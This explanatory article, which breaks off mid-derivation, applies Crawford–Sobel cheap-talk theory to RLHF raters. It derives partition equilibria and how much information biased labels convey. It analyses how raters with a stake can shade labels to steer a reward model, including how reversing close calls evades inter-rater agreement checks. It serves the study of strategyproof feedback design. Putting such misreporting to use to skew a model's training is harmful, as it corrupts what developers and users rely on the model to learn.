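# When biased human feedback still informs a reward model: the Crawford–Sobel theory of cheap talk applied to raters

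## What a reward model learns from raters, and why a rater may have a stake

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to text written by a language model. Developers fit it to human judgments, then use its scores to train the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters (also called annotators or labelers) supply the judgments, and a label is what a rater reports about a response. Standard RLHF treats labels as honest, if noisy, measurements of quality. But a rater who cares how the finished model behaves, and understands how labels change it, has a reason to report something other than their honest judgment.

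In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an informed sender who advises a receiver on a decision when the two want somewhat different outcomes. The advice is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel proved that the advice can still convey some information if the two parties' interests are close, but none if they are far enough apart. Whether this result applies to raters depends first on what happens to a label after the rater submits it.

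### From labels to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. Raters rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. When several raters have seen the same output, developers combine their rankings. They then fit a reward model that can score any output, including ones no rater has seen. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

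The rankings are the preference data. In the most common format, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale, for instance from 1 (the first is much better) to 5 (the second is much better). Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers usually reduce the answer to a binary signal before training, which discards much of this detail. They also collect labels through consumer products, using thumbs-up buttons or showing a user two answers side by side. Vendors deliver professional labels in weekly batches, and a smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000.

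Some labels come from other AI systems. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one summarizer on AI labels and another on human labels. Human judges preferred the first to a baseline 71% of the time and the second to the same baseline 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Lambert notes that the split between human and AI work for the newest models is not public.

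Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives two example responses to a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose that a partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4.

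To compare scores with labels, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. The prediction depends only on their difference, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. In the example the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.69.

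Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. Equivalently, the training procedure minimizes the logistic loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater picks A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater picks B. The less likely the label was under the current scores, the larger the loss and the more training changes the scores.

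The finished reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize its average reward, minus β times a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of producing A over B equal the original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the original model produced both answers equally often and β is 1, a reward gap of 0.8 makes A about 2.2 times as likely as B.

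### What one label does

The update rule is the fixed procedure by which the learner (the reward model, or any other system that turns labels into rewards) changes its estimates when it receives a label. Under the logistic loss, if the two scores can be adjusted independently, each label raises the chosen response's score by η(1 − P) and lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and P is the probability the learner had given to the label it received. With η = 0.5, the sky example gives the following results.

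| | Before the label | After the label "A" | After the label "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1.200 | 1.355 | 0.855 |
| Score of B | 0.400 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| Gap | 0.800 | 1.110 | 0.110 |
| Predicted chance that a rater picks A | 69% | 75% | 53% |
| Odds of A over B in the tuned language model (β = 1) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The label "B" moves each score by 0.345, more than twice as far as the label "A", because the model had given B the lower probability. Whatever the scores were beforehand, the gap between them after one label differs from the gap after the other by 2η, which is 1 here, so a rater with a motive can change the gap by that amount by switching the label. Over many labels, the scores settle where the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose A. If 80% choose it, the gap settles at 1.39, and if shading brings that share down to 60%, the gap settles at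 0.41.

In practice, a reward model is a language model with an added layer that outputs one score, so each label changes parameters that all responses share. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of the change is the prediction error, 1 − P, multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. A pair that differs in one decisive logical mistake produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly, while a pair that differs in tone and content throughout produces a strong one. A rater therefore seems to have more influence over manner and stance than over fine points of correctness.

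A rater who "understands the rule" knows which way a label moves the reward model's scores, that a surprising label moves them more, and that the formula has no term for who gave the label or why. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey of learned voting and aggregation rules, treats annotators who understand this as strategic agents. In practice, raters have only partial knowledge, because the loss function is in textbooks but they normally can't see the current scores, the learning rate or the other raters' labels.

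### Interest and error

A label can depart from true quality because of bias or error, and the theory of cheap talk is only about bias. Bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense is the gap between the reward the rater wants the learner to assign and the reward the developer wants it to assign. A rater can have a large bias and still judge quality perfectly. Error comes from haste, fatigue, misreading or the lack of an opinion, not from wanting a different reward.

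Raters' labels contain plenty of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record no preference, citing survey research in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random replies. In their analysis of two rating datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Laziness also contributes, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that unsupervised raters will give random labels to save effort.

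Random errors would average out, but the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found is biased in one direction, so biased labels don't prove that a rater has a stake. A rater who overrates long answers out of habit and one who wants chatbots to write at length may give identical labels. One could distinguish them by telling both that the developer will discard their labels. The first would rate as before, while the second would no longer have a reason to misreport their preferences.

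*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction formally. Each labeler in its model has a personal reward function. A truthful labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that function, including the noise. A strategic labeler's choices follow the probabilities for a different function, picked to pull the final model toward what the labeler wants. Having unusual tastes therefore doesn't count as misreporting. A strategic labeler also differs from one who corrupts data to do damage, because a strategic labeler has no reason to lie when lying gains nothing.

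### Three raters with a stake

A contractor with a political view may have a stake in how the model turns out. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, and told them that their answers would help train future models. Conservatives rated the responses about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. When separate models were tuned on equal numbers of ratings from each group, those tuned on liberals' ratings came out 5.0 percentage points ahead of those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The ratings may all have been sincere, but the experiment shows that the stake is real, because a different set of labels produces a measurably different model.

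A user who wants more of a certain style has a smaller stake and fewer constraints. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that the answers go into a future reward model. A user tired of headings and bullet points can pick the plainer response every time, even when the other is more accurate. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts such unvetted users with the contracted professionals considered in most research on annotators' incentives.

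Experts are now often hired to train models that affect their own trade. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a listing on Mercor, a company that sells training data. The listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to test and refine AI systems built to replicate their work. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One of them, Katya, had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT before Mercor invited her to train a model to do that work.

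An adviser in this position might mark down a response that handles a pension question well and favour one that sends the client to a licensed professional. There are reasons to doubt that many do. The adviser keeps the hourly fee, whereas any protection for the trade is shared among all its members and depends on many other raters. Katya also enjoyed the job. She had a motive and an opportunity to bias her labels, but there is no sign that she did.

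### The rating task as a sender–receiver game

Crawford and Sobel's model has few parts, and each has a counterpart in rating.

| In the game | In the rating task |
|---|---|
| Sender | Rater |
| Receiver | Learner |
| State, θ | True quality of the response |
| Message | Label |
| Action, a | Learned reward |
| Bias, b | How far the reward the rater wants lies above or below the one the developer wants |

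In the version that most later work uses, the receiver's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the sender's is −(a − θ − b)². The receiver does best when the action equals the state, and the sender does best when it equals the state plus the bias b. If quality is measured from 0 to 1, a response is worth 0.6 and the rater's bias is 0.1, the developer wants a learned reward of 0.6 and the rater wants 0.7. This model fits best when a rater scores one response at a time. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead make the labeler's payoff depend on the behaviour of the final language model, arguing that people care about what the model does rather than about its intermediate estimates. Treating the learned reward as the action keeps the game simple, and that reward determines what the training aims at.

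The developer decides what counts as "true quality". Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. In the first role, θ is whatever the designers would have said. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had instructed its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology". A tutor who thought that instruction wrongheaded would be biased in the technical sense, even if outsiders found the tutor's politics moderate. In the third role, the developer is asking partly for the rater's own wish, so it makes little sense to measure a single rater's bias against some separate truth.

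### How cheap a label is

A rater's label largely has the three properties of cheap talk. Clicking "B" takes no more effort than clicking "A", and neither click commits the rater to anything on the next pair. The label is also hard to check. *How Humans Help LLMs* observes that preference data, unlike image labels, typically have no "true label", because raters may legitimately differ. The finished model can't serve as a check either, because any one rater's effect on it is too delayed and noisy.

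Paid raters face more controls than users who click a thumbs-up button. Coyne lists the usual ones: comparison with "gold-standard" labels written by the designers, measures of agreement among raters, and removal from the pool after too many unexpected answers. One worker, Katya, had to install monitoring software, and other workers later reviewed her output.

Under these controls, labels stop being cheap talk only where the penalty depends on which label the rater gives. Monitoring software can catch idleness, but it cannot show which of two adequate answers a rater honestly prefers. Dismissal deters bad labels if it follows from them, but Katya's first project ended without warning for everyone on it, careful and careless raters alike. Pay can even give raters a new motive to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists payment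 and influence among the reasons workers may do so, and a rater whose pay depends on agreement with other raters gains by reporting what they are likely to say.

Agreement checks also leave raters considerable room to misreport. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI, in early work, selected raters who agreed with one another 76% of the time, and that Anthropic's researchers saw 63% agreement among theirs. Suppose an honest rater matches a colleague on 76% of two-way choices. If the rater reverses one label in ten at random, the match rate falls only to about 71%. If the rater reverses labels only on close calls, where colleagues split evenly, the expected match rate stays the same, so a paid professional can misreport on those pairs with about as little risk as an anonymous user.

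## How much a biased sender can reveal: the Crawford–Sobel result

In the standard version of the game, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)² and the sender's is (a − θ − b)². Both players know the distribution of θ and the bias b. We can assume b is positive, because a negative b gives the mirror image.

Crawford and Sobel studied equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In every state, the sender must like the result of the message they send at least as much as the result of any other. The receiver must choose the best response to each message, given the states in which the sender sends it. With a squared loss, that response is the average of θ over those states, so the receiver's estimates are correct on average. If the responses a rater labels "good" are worth 0.7 on average, the learned reward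 after "good" is 0.7, whatever the word suggests.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the sender always reports θ exactly and the receiver believes every report. With a bias of 0.05, a sender who sees 0.60 wants the action 0.65 and can get it by reporting 0.65. The sender gains by exaggerating in nearly every other state too, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. The receiver might correct for this by subtracting 0.05 from each report, but then the sender would add 0.10, and a correction of 0.10 would lead the sender to add 0.15. No correction removes the incentive to exaggerate, because as long as the receiver can work out θ exactly from the message, a sender in state θ can send the message that belongs to state θ + b.

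This argument depends on the sender being able to lie by a small amount. Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture *Cheap Talk* gives an example with only four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If b is 3/16, a sender in state 0 does better by claiming 1/4, which cuts the loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)². If b is below 1/8, even the smallest lie overshoots what the sender wants by more than the truth falls short of it, so the sender tells the truth. For any fixed bias, a fine enough grid of states makes lying worthwhile again.

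Some rating tasks have only a few states. If a rater only judges whether a program runs, and the states are 0 and 1, honest reporting is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1/2. Helpfulness and tone come in degrees, so the continuous model fits them better.

### Deriving the intervals

With continuous states, the sender and receiver can still communicate if the messages are vague. The sender then can't tell small lies, because it can only choose among a few messages, which lead the receiver to actions that are far apart.

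If a sender in one state prefers the higher of two actions, a sender in any higher state does too. The states that lead to each action therefore form an interval, and the sender in effect reveals only which interval θ lies in. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, called a partition equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof.

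Call the boundaries between intervals t_1, t_2 and so on, with t_0 = 0 and t_N = 1 for N intervals. Because θ is uniform, the receiver's best action for each interval is its midpoint:

a_i = (t_(i−1) + t_i) / 2

A sender whose state is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the action below and the action above. If that sender strictly preferred one of them, so would senders just across the boundary, and the boundary would move. The boundary sender wants the action t_i + b, so this point must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

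t_i + b = (a_i + a_(i+1)) / 2

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

t_(i+1) − t_i = (t_i − t_(i−1)) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The boundary sender leans upward, so the higher message has to be made less attractive, which requires widening its interval until its midpoint is too high even for them. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) contains the same derivation for a game in which the bias varies and confirms that the boundary conditions suffice. With squared losses, a sender who cannot gain by moving to a neighbouring message cannot gain by moving to a distant one either.

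The lengths must add up to 1. If the first interval has length L, then

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1, so L = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b

The first interval has a positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, so two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) states the general rule that the largest possible number of intervals drops from N + 1 to N when b reaches 1/(2N(N + 1)).

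A direct argument also gives the limit of 1/4. Without any information, the receiver chooses 0.5. A sender who has seen the worst possible state, 0, wants the action b, but gets 0 by revealing the state and 0.5 by sending an uninformative message. Once b reaches 1/4, 0.5 is at least as close to b as 0 is, so this sender gains nothing by revealing the state. Senders who have seen better states want higher actions, so they won't send a message that lowers the action either.

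### A bias of 0.05, worked through

With b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three intervals, which correspond to three labels in the rating task. The first interval has length 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.133, and each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before it.

| Label | True quality | Length of interval | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
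| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) use the same bias in their example and get the same numbers, written as fractions of 30.

At both boundaries, the rater is indifferent between the two adjacent labels. A rater who sees a response worth 0.133 wants a reward of 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both the low and middle rewards. A rater who sees 0.467 wants 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both the middle and high rewards. Away from the boundaries, raters strictly prefer the correct label. At a true quality of 0.3, the rater wants 0.35. The middle reward is 0.05 away from this and the high reward is 0.383 away, so exaggerating would leave the rater worse off.

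The learner can tell a response worth 0.10 from one worth 0.20, but gives the same reward of 0.733 to a response worth 0.50 and one worth 0.95. When raters want higher rewards than the developer does, their criticism is more precise than their praise. The financial adviser who wants good pension answers marked down would instead give more precise praise, because praise goes against the adviser's interest.

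### How much information survives

The learner's remaining uncertainty is the variance of θ within the intervals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the Crawford–Sobel game as a benchmark for language models, gives the receiver's expected loss as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. For b = 0.05, this is

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) / 12 = 0.0159

For any bias, and any number of intervals that the bias allows, the same sum comes to

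residual variance = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss there would be if the N labels covered equal ranges. The second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. Before any label arrives, the variance of θ is 1/12, or 0.0833. The explained share is the fraction of this variance that the labels remove, which is 1 − 1/N² − 4b²(N² − 1). It is 100% if the labels determine θ exactly and 0% if they provide no information about it.

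| Bias, b | Most intervals possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 48% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 27% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 6% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A bias of only 0.01 merges the top quarter of the scale into one label. The explained share is still 96% because the other six labels cover narrow intervals and even the widest interval is short compared with the whole range. Labels from such a rater would be nearly as good as honest ones for a developer who mainly wants to weed out bad responses, but a developer who wants to pick the best of several excellent responses would learn much less from them.

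The explained share falls fairly steadily as the bias b grows, staying close to 1 − 4b. It equals 1 − 4b exactly at each bias where an interval disappears, and in between it is never more than about 8 percentage points higher. The share doesn't drop suddenly when the number of labels changes, because an interval shrinks to zero width before it disappears. At b = 0.15, the rater gives the low label to the worst fifth of responses. At b = 0.24, the rater gives it to only one response in fifty, and the other label, which covers everything else, raises the learned reward only from 0.50 to 0.51. At b = 0.25 the low label disappears and the remaining one applies to every response, so it conveys no information at this or any larger bias.

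The threshold of 1/4, which is a quarter of the range of θ or about 0.87 of its standard deviation, would change with a different distribution or loss function. A reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit, so inferring a rater's b from them requires first deciding how much quality varies. For a wider class of preferences, and under an additional condition, Crawford and Sobel proved that the most informative equilibrium becomes more useful to the receiver as the two players' preferences move closer.

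### More than one equilibrium

The table shows the best case for each bias, but a babbling equilibrium also always exists. In it, the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the sender gains nothing by informing a receiver who ignores the messages, and the receiver gains nothing by listening to noise. This is true even at b = 0, when the players want the same thing.

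There is one equilibrium for each number of intervals, from one (babbling) up to the number in the finest partition. With b = 0.05 there are three equilibria. The last row of the next table shows full honesty for comparison, although it is not an equilibrium.

| Outcome | Cut points | Actions | Explained share | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | none | 0.5 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
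| Two intervals | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 72% | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 81% | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full honesty | – | θ | 100% | 0 | 0.0025 |

The sender's average loss is always b² more than the receiver's. The receiver's actions are right on average, so the sender cannot raise the average action above 0.5 by any choice of messages in equilibrium. Since the b² gap is fixed, equilibria differ only in how closely the action follows the state, and both players want it to follow closely. Before θ is known, they therefore agree that the finest partition is the best equilibrium. The sender would do better still if bound to tell the truth, which would cut their average loss from 0.0184 to 0.0025.

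The players' agreement on the finest partition ends once the sender has seen the state. A sender who sees 0.45 wants the action 0.50, which babbling delivers, while the finest partition delivers 0.30. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, point out that whenever there are several equilibria, babbling gives some sender their favourite action. They therefore do not consider the players' earlier agreement a compelling reason to expect the finest partition.

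The usual methods for ruling out equilibria fail here because they only restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. Messages cost nothing, so a babbling sender can use all of them at random, which leaves no message unexpected. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed an alternative test, which assumes that some unused messages always exist and that the receiver must sometimes take them literally. This test rules out too much, since in the uniform case with squared losses, no equilibrium passes it whenever there is more than one.

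Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate" (NITS), under which the sender in the lowest state must like the equilibrium at least as much as proving that the state is 0. With b = 0.05, this sender wants the action 0.05. If they proved the state, the receiver would choose 0, which is 0.05 away. Babbling leads to an action 0.45 away and the two-interval equilibrium to one 0.15 away, so both fail. The three-interval equilibrium gives 0.067, only 0.017 away, and passes. In this model, the condition requires the first interval to be no longer than 4b. A longer one would leave room for another interval below it, so only the finest partition survives.

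Chen and colleagues give several reasons why an equilibrium should meet this condition, and two of them suit raters well. In the first, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In the second, the sender faces a small penalty for lying. In both cases, if higher states always lead to the same or higher messages, the equilibria approach ones that satisfy the condition as the chances or the penalty shrink to zero. The lying-penalty result also requires higher messages to lead to the same or higher actions. Rater pools surely include honest people, and many raters would feel some discomfort about lying. But the proof concerns honesty that is vanishingly rare or weak. If half of the raters are honest, the game is different and has its own equilibria.

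The players may also reach the finest partition by trial and error. Gordon and colleagues assume that the messages have a natural order, such as low to high, which both players respect. The sender and receiver then repeatedly choose their best response to each other's last strategy. Suppose b is 0.05 and a rater starts by splitting the scale into equal thirds, so the learner's rewards are 0.167, 0.500 and 0.833. The rater's best response is to move the cut points down from 0.333 and 0.667 to 0.283 and 0.617, which gives the higher labels to more responses. The learner lowers its rewards to match, and the rater moves the cut points again. If they take turns, each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the finest partition's cut points, 0.133 and 0.467, and after ten rounds the rater's cut points are within 0.012 of them. Gordon and colleagues proved that such a process converges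 to the finest partition from any starting point, if there are at least as many messages as intervals.

A second argument in their paper removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It leads to the same partition and also implies that the sender uses only the highest messages. On a five-point scale, a rater with b = 0.05 would use only 3, 4 and 5. Inflated labels can therefore still be useful, as long as the learner tracks what each label has come to mean.

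Small frictions seem to favour informative outcomes more generally. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites work by Francesc Dilmé on a Crawford–Sobel game with a small communication cost, in which only highly informative equilibria survive. These results make the finest partition a reasonable benchmark for rating, but experiments are needed to show whether people reach it.

### Assumptions a rater may violate

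Crawford and Sobel's model has a one-dimensional state and a one-dimensional action. But responses vary in several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and a rater may have a stake in only one of them. Wolitzky's lecture presents a theorem by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh for senders whose preferences over actions do not depend on the state. On one dimension, a sender who always wants a higher action can convey nothing. With two or more dimensions, some informative equilibrium exists under mild conditions, because the sender can report on a direction in which they have nothing to gain. This result may be fragile, since according to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics showed that informative communication in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model disappears if the receiver is uncertain in certain ways about what the sender wants.

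The model also has only one message, whereas a paid rater may submit thousands of labels. Repetition can help the receiver a great deal. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines a repeated Crawford–Sobel game in which players can punish each other by switching to less informative play, as long as they would not both prefer to abandon the punishment. The receiver's best payoff falls as the bias grows but always stays above the babbling payoff, so the threshold of 1/4 applies only to a single exchange. Repetition helps only if the rater expects to lose something later by misreporting now, which is doubtful for an anonymous user or a contractor in the last week of a project.

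The receiver in the Crawford–Sobel model always chooses the best response to each message and cannot commit in advance to doing anything else. Reward models depart most clearly from this assumption, since they follow a fixed update rule. Wolitzky notes that a receiver who can commit to a rule can achieve outcomes that are impossible in the cheap-talk game, because the rule doesn't have to be the best response to each message after it arrives.

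Finally, the receiver in the model knows the sender's bias, b. A developer may know that financial advisers have a reason to mark down a rival product but not whether a particular adviser cares. The effect of this uncertainty depends on which biases the developer thinks are possible.

### When the receiver does not know the bias

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, model investors who read a financial analyst's report without knowing whether the analyst's interests match their own. Any such uncertainty prevents even an unbiased analyst from fully revealing what they know. There are equilibria in which analysts report only broad categories, like the ratings that brokerages publish. Under certain conditions, an unbiased analyst can credibly convey bad news but never good news, because a biased analyst would report good news too.

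Suppose that in the uniform game a rater is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 1, which means wanting the maximum reward for every response. In one equilibrium, the unbiased rater reports the exact quality of any response worth less than 0.586 and calls everything else "high", while the biased rater calls everything "high". The learner gives "high" responses a reward of 0.586, their average quality when averaged over both types of rater. The unbiased rater can't get a higher reward for a response worth 0.95, because the biased rater would copy any message that achieved it.

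In this equilibrium, the explained share is 31%. If the learner could tell the two raters apart, it could learn everything from the unbiased one and nothing from the other, for an average of 50%. The developer therefore loses more than a third of the available information to uncertainty about the bias, and the entire loss is in what the learner can infer from the unbiased rater's praise.

Unbiased raters may also misreport. Chung and Harbaugh analysed an expert who recommends one of two products to a customer who may also buy nothing. When the customer is unsure whether the expert favours one product, a biased expert lies more than when the bias is known. An unbiased expert misreports in favour of the other product, because the customer finds a recommendation more persuasive when it could not have come from bias. A rater who worries about seeming partisan might likewise mark down responses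 that lean towards their own side.

Uncertainty about an expert's bias can also help. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares experts who must disclose their bias with experts who need not, and finds that in many cases both sides do better without disclosure. Hiding the bias can make the more biased expert communicate more precisely, and can do the same for the less biased expert if the possible biases point in opposite directions.

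Suppose that a rater is equally likely to want rewards 0.25 higher or 0.25 lower than the developer does. If the direction were known, the bias would be at the threshold and the labels would carry no information. If only the rater knows the direction, there is an equilibrium with two labels, whose rewards are 0.3125 and 0.6875. The midpoint between them is 0.5, so a rater chooses the high label whenever the reward they want exceeds 0.5. The upward-biased rater does this for responses with quality above 0.25, and the downward-biased rater for those with quality above 0.75. Across both types of rater, responses given the high label have an average quality of 0.6875, so the learner has no reason to change the reward it assigns to that label.

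The explained share in this case is 42%, compared with zero when the bias is disclosed. The rater's average loss is also lower, at 0.064 instead of 0.146. When the bias is known to be upward, the learner discounts high labels completely. When it could be in either direction, the two possibilities partly cancel, so the learner still has reason to respond to the label.

These examples suggest that knowing a rater's bias helps a developer if some raters are close to unbiased and the rest all lean the same way, as might happen when experts rate a system that competes with their profession. It can do harm if raters lean strongly in opposite directions, as they might on a divisive political question, and the learner would discount each rater's labels given the direction of that rater's bias.

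A developer who wants to know a rater's bias cannot necessarily find out by asking. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds a stage to the uniform game in which the sender says whether their bias is high or low before seeing the state. With a single sender, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which this answer is truthful and affects how the receiver acts on later advice. A sender with a high bias gains by claiming a low one, because the receiver then discounts high messages less. The receiver could offer a finer partition to senders who admit to a high bias, but a partition fine enough to persuade them would also lead senders with a low bias to claim a high one.

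Competition for the job can change this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when two senders state their biases and the receiver hires only one, both can tell the truth in equilibrium if their payoffs from not being hired fall within certain limits. A questionnaire about politics or outside employment would therefore be more informative before a developer chooses its raters than after, but only if the applicants badly want the work.

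## What changes when the learner follows a fixed rule the rater knows

Crawford and Sobel's receiver interprets every message in light of the sender's strategy, which is why their equilibrium can't include exact reports. A trained reward model instead applies a set formula to each label, whatever the rater's motive.

The rater's task becomes simpler because they only need to find the label that makes a known formula produce the reward they want. How much the learner can infer from these labels depends on the formula. The learner may take labels at face value, follow a published rule that the developer has promised not to change, or keep re-estimating what each label means from the rater's past behaviour. The uniform game with a known upward bias b allows an exact comparison of these three approaches.

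### A learner that takes labels at face value

A face-value learner sets the reward equal to the label. A reward model fitted to numerical scores by least squares works this way, since it learns to predict the average score that raters give to similar responses and does not adjust for their motives. A rater who sees a response worth θ wants the reward to be θ + b, and gets it by reporting θ + b. If the response is worth more than 1 − b, θ + b is above the top of the scale, so the rater's best report is 1.

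The learner's error is therefore b for responses worth less than 1 − b, and 1 − θ for the rest. Averaging the squared errors gives

loss = b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = b² − (2/3)b³

At b = 0.25, the smallest bias at which the rater's labels convey no information in the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, the credulous learner's average loss is 0.052. A learner that ignored the rater and gave every response a reward of 0.5 would lose 0.083 on average. The credulous learner does better than the sophisticated one because its rater can exaggerate successfully and has no reason to be vague, so the rater gives each quality below 0.75 its own label. The rater also does better, with an average loss of b³/3, or 0.005, compared with 0.146 when the learner ignores the labels. Ignoring the rater becomes the better policy only when b exceeds about 0.326.

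Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, arrived at the same strategy by asking what happens in the Crawford–Sobel game if the receiver believes every message. Such a receiver in effect lets the sender choose any action on the scale. They conclude that a receiver who is certain to be naive does better than one who is certain to be sophisticated. They state no upper limit on the bias, but the formula above implies that when the bias exceeds 0.326, the sophisticated receiver, who ignores the sender, does better.

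The labels also contain more information than a face-value learner uses. At b = 0.25 they identify quality exactly for the bottom three quarters of responses and roughly for the top quarter, so their explained share is 98%. Nearly all of the learner's loss comes from the added 0.25, which a developer who knew b could subtract.

### The exaggeration race

If the developer subtracts 0.25 from every label, the loss on labels already collected falls from 0.052 to 0.005. But once raters learn of a correction, they exaggerate more to offset it. The next table shows successive rounds of correction and adaptation at b = 0.25. The last column gives the learner's loss after raters have adapted to that round's correction.

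| Round | Learner subtracts | Rater adds | Responses given the top label | Explained share of the labels | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 98% | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75% | 58% | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.146 |

By the fourth round, the rater gives every response the top label, even a worthless one. The learner subtracts 0.75 from that label and gives every response a reward of 0.25, which is worse than ignoring the rater and using 0.5.

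The race between inflation and correction destroys information only because the scale has a top. With each round of inflation, more responses get the highest label, and no later correction can separate them. If the scale had no limit, the labels would keep rising, but each quality would still have its own label.

A smaller bias slows the race. At b = 0.05, every response would reach the top label after 20 rounds. The race would also overshoot the three-label equilibrium, which a learner can reach only by adjusting each label separately instead of subtracting the same constant from all of them.

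### A learner bound to a published rule

The learner's loss is lowest in the second round. If the developer subtracted 0.25 from each label and promised never to adjust again, raters would add 0.50 and get exactly the rewards they wanted, up to a ceiling of 0.75, the reward for a label of 1. Raters would completely undo the subtraction below that ceiling, so the rule would help the learner only by capping the reward.

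To find the best cap in general, call it c. The rater gets θ + b for every response worth less than c − b, and c for every response worth more. The learner's loss is

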